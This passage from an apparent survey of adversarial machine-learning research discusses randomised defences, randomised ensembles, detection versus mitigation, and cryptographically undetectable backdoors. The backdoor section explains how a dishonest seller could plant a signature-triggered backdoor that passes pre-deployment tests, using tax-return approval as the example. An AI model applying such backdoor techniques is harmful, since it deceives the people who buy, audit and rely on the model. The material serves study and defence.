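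In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage attackers gain by repeating their attempts against a randomised defence. They tested it on CIFAR-10 classifiers that used randomised smoothing. One version drew new noise for every answer, and the other always used the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, the version with new noise became less accurate than the fixed one, even when each answer was decided by a vote over 100 noisy copies of the input.

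Reusing the same noise is risky because an attacker who learns it can tailor inputs to it. Lucas and colleagues gave an attacker this knowledge and found that smoothing with fixed noise was as accurate under attack as smoothing with random noise once the vote used about five copies. They concluded that smoothing gets its measured robustness from combining several answers, not from the noise being unpredictable.

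Their results were less clear for DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to a picture and then cleans it with an image-generating model. Accuracy under attack was 88% with new noise each time, 83% when the defence alternated between two fixed noise patterns, and 67% with only one. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remained without randomness. But accuracy still fell by 21 percentage points, and the test doesn't show whether the lost robustness was real protection or came from random gradients that misled the attack.

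Fixing the noise also invalidates smoothing's certificate, which depends on random samples that the attacker can't anticipate. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing randomness from classifiers that add noise, with a proof that they keep their performance. The method also applies to the procedure that computes the certified radius.

The 87% figure assumes that the attacker can easily make many attempts and that nobody reacts to failures. These assumptions are reasonable for a classifier that only returns an answer, but a detector raises an alarm at each failed attempt. An attacker with a 2% chance of success per attempt would set off an average of 49 alarms before the first success. An operator who blocks an account after five alarms limits the attacker to about a 10% chance of success per account.

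### When a random choice beats a fixed model

A randomised ensemble picks one of several classifiers at random for each input and returns its answer. This takes no more computation than running a single model. In the usual theory, the attacker knows all the classifiers and the probability of each being picked, but not which one will be picked, and gets one attempt.

Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, derive exactly how much the random choice gains. For a given photograph, let V be the share of classifiers that the attacker could fool if allowed a different change for each, and M the largest share that a single change can fool. Each share counts a classifier by its chance of being picked. The error rate of the ensemble under attack is then

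average of M = average of V − average of (V − M),

where the averages are over photographs. The average of V is the mean error rate of the individual classifiers. If an attacker can fool four of five equally likely classifiers separately but at most two together, V is 80%, M is 40%, and the random choice halves the attacker's chance on that photograph. A joint failure is the case where M is 100%.

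The difference V − M is the "matching penny gap", named after a game in which one player wins only by guessing which side of a coin the other has chosen. An ensemble beats its best member only if the average gap is larger than the difference between the members' mean error rate and the best member's. If the mean is 45% and the best is 40%, the average gap must exceed 5 percentage points. Classifiers with parallel boundaries have no gap, because a change that fools one member also fools every member that is more vulnerable.

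#### Two labels

With only two labels, some fixed rule always does at least as well as choosing between models at random. Suppose a developer tosses a coin to choose between two spam filters. She could instead use a fixed rule and mark a message as spam if either filter does, or only if both do. If the attacker can fool both filters with one change, both rules fail and so does the coin toss. If the attacker can fool only one filter at a time, exactly one of the rules fails, and the coin toss fails half the time. The coin toss's error rate is therefore the average of the two rules' error rates, so the better rule does at least as well.

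The same argument applies to larger ensembles, where the fixed rule is a weighted vote, and to classifiers that add noise to the input, where the fixed rule is a form of smoothing. But a vote requires the developer to run every member on every input, and the right threshold depends on the data. The vote may also be a more complex model than any member. Two linear classifiers combined by "either" do not have a single straight boundary, so a developer restricted to linear models can gain from choosing between them at random.

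#### More than two labels

With three labels, a classifier that chooses at random can beat every fixed classifier. Suppose the input is a photograph of a bus, a truck or a crocodile, each equally likely, and the attacker can turn any two of the photographs into the same picture, but not all three. A fixed classifier gives each shared picture one label, so the attacker can make it mislabel at least one photograph in any pair. At most one of the three is therefore safe, and the error rate under attack is at least 2/3. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible labels for each shared picture is wrong half the time, whichever photograph the attacker starts from.

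In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (2025), Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues construct several datasets where randomising greatly reduces the lowest possible error rate. They also identify three conditions the data must meet for randomising to help.

The random classifier has an advantage only if the attacker is limited to one attempt. With ten attempts at each photograph, the attacker in this example has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once. The best fixed classifier still protects one photograph in three, however often the attacker tries.

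#### Claims and tests

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, proved that a suitable random mixture of two classifiers beats any fixed classifier. This is compatible with the result for two labels because their attacker is also penalised for changing inputs, whereas the attacker in the two-label result can make any change within the budget without penalty.

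Early experiments suggested that randomised ensembles were much more robust than a single adversarially trained network. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, proved that the usual adaptive attacks can give a false sense of security. For example, moving a picture left might fool one of two classifiers, and moving it right might fool the other. The average of their gradients may then be close to zero, so the attack leaves the picture where it is and fools neither, although moving it either way would succeed half the time. They designed an attack without this problem and found the ensembles more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks.

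*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) analyses when such ensembles are useful at all and gives upper and lower bounds on their error rate under attack. Finding the largest group of members that a single change to the input can fool is a combinatorial problem, and with 20 members there are over a million possible groups. The formulas assume that the attacker always solves it. A real attacker may do worse, so an ensemble with a high theoretical error rate could still take a lot of computation to attack. The proofs that a good fixed rule exists also don't provide a way to train the members.

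### Backdoors that no test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that if a model's seller is dishonest, comparing it with a trusted near-equivalent model before deployment can be useless, even on millions of inputs.

Their main construction uses digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can verify a signature on a message, but only the holder of the matching secret key can produce one in a reasonable time. The seller trains an honest model and adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid signature. The combined model gives the answer the seller wants if it does, and the honest model's answer otherwise.

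In the earlier example of a model that looks for fraudulent tax returns, the seller could hide the signature in the last digits of the amounts. Changing those digits to form a valid signature would get almost any return approved. A tax office that can only query the model would have to find an input with a valid signature to detect the backdoor, which would mean forging one. The result therefore assumes that secure signatures exist, as does much of internet security. Attack tests fail for the same reason. The model has an adversarial input close to every ordinary one, but a tester without the key can't find those that use the backdoor.

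This construction hides the backdoor only from someone who can't look inside the model. For certain models that learn from randomly generated features, the seller can plant a backdoor that stays hidden even from a buyer who has the weights and the training data. The seller follows the prescribed training method and tampers only with its random numbers. This result also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

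The two results rule out some comparisons made before deployment. Querying the suspect model and its neighbours on test inputs can't reveal a signature-based backdoor, whatever the rule for comparing the answers. For the random-feature models, every practical test of the weights fails, so altering the weights and watching how the copies behave won't help either. The proofs don't rule out such tests for other architectures, including the large networks in commercial use.

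These proofs also don't rule out comparisons made when an input arrives. Once the seller submits a signed tax return, the tax office has an example of the trigger. A neighbour from an honest supplier doesn't check signatures, so its output depends on the return's contents and differs from the backdoored model's. This fails if the same seller planted the backdoor in both models. Running the model again on a slightly altered input might also work, because changing a single digit of a signed message normally invalidates the signature. However, a seller could try to design a trigger that survives small changes. The oblivious defence described earlier reconstructs an answer without running the model on the suspicious input.

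These proofs assume the defender has limited computing power, since a buyer with unlimited time could forge a signature and expose the backdoor. The attacker needs little computation but must control the training. The proofs do not help an outsider who only sends inputs. Cruder backdoors, such as one triggered by a white square, can still leave traces that the tests described earlier detect.

### When it is easier to answer correctly than to detect

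*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence. Detection must raise an alarm whenever the deployed model's answers are wrong, while mitigation may replace those answers with its own and must either answer correctly or raise an alarm. In both cases, an honest developer trains a model, the attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs, and the defender responds. The attacker may change the inputs in any way but has limited computing time and fewer training examples than the developer.

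For classification, a detector can provably be turned into a mitigator, and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if it passes on the deployed model's answers together with any alarm. The reverse conversion is a comparison defence, in which the defender runs the mitigator and raises an alarm if its answers differ from the deployed model's on too many inputs.

Suppose the tolerated error rate is 1%. On ordinary batches, the two sets of answers are each wrong on at most 2% of inputs, with high probability. They then differ on at most 4%, so the defender sets the alarm threshold at 4%. If an attack makes the deployed model wrong on more than 7% of inputs while the mitigator is wrong on at most 3%, the answers differ on more than 4% and the alarm goes off.

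Unlike Tramèr's construction, this one takes hardly more computation than the original defence. But converting a detector into a mitigator is almost trivial here because the mitigator may refuse to answer, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always answer.

Comparison works for image classification because two correct labels for the same picture are identical. Two good summaries of the same email usually differ, so a defender who raised an alarm at every difference would flag nearly every email. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that for at least one generative task no detector works, even though mitigation is possible.

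In this purpose-built task, each input has a difficulty level k, and a valid answer is another input of level at least k + √k (rounding the root down). An answer to an input of level 100 therefore has level 110 or more. A model trained on K examples can handle levels up to about K. The attacker starts with an easy input and feeds the model its own answers, each harder than the last, until the model fails. For K = 10,000, this takes roughly 200 steps.

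Half of all ordinary inputs in this task are encrypted, and the attacker encrypts the hard input too. The defender can't tell it from an ordinary encrypted input, so any detector that lets ordinary inputs through also lets the attack through. This holds even if the detector uses many more examples than training did. A mitigator needs only about √K extra examples that the attacker hasn't seen, on the order of 100 here. These examples make the model slightly stronger, which is enough for it to answer the hardest input the attacker can reach.

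Models trained on the same number of examples all fail on these attacks, while a model with slightly more training doesn't. A developer who needs a model to compare against would therefore gain nothing by retraining with the same amount of data. The model with more training would help, but only by supplying its own answer.

The proof covers attackers whose computing time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, but it does not estimate that time in hours or money. It also assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows calculations on data without decrypting it. It does not show that summarising emails or answering questions has the same structure as the problem in the proof.

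Agent defences such as MELON largely avoid the problem of multiple correct answers by comparing actions instead of text. A payment usually has only one correct recipient, while a summary can be worded well in many ways.
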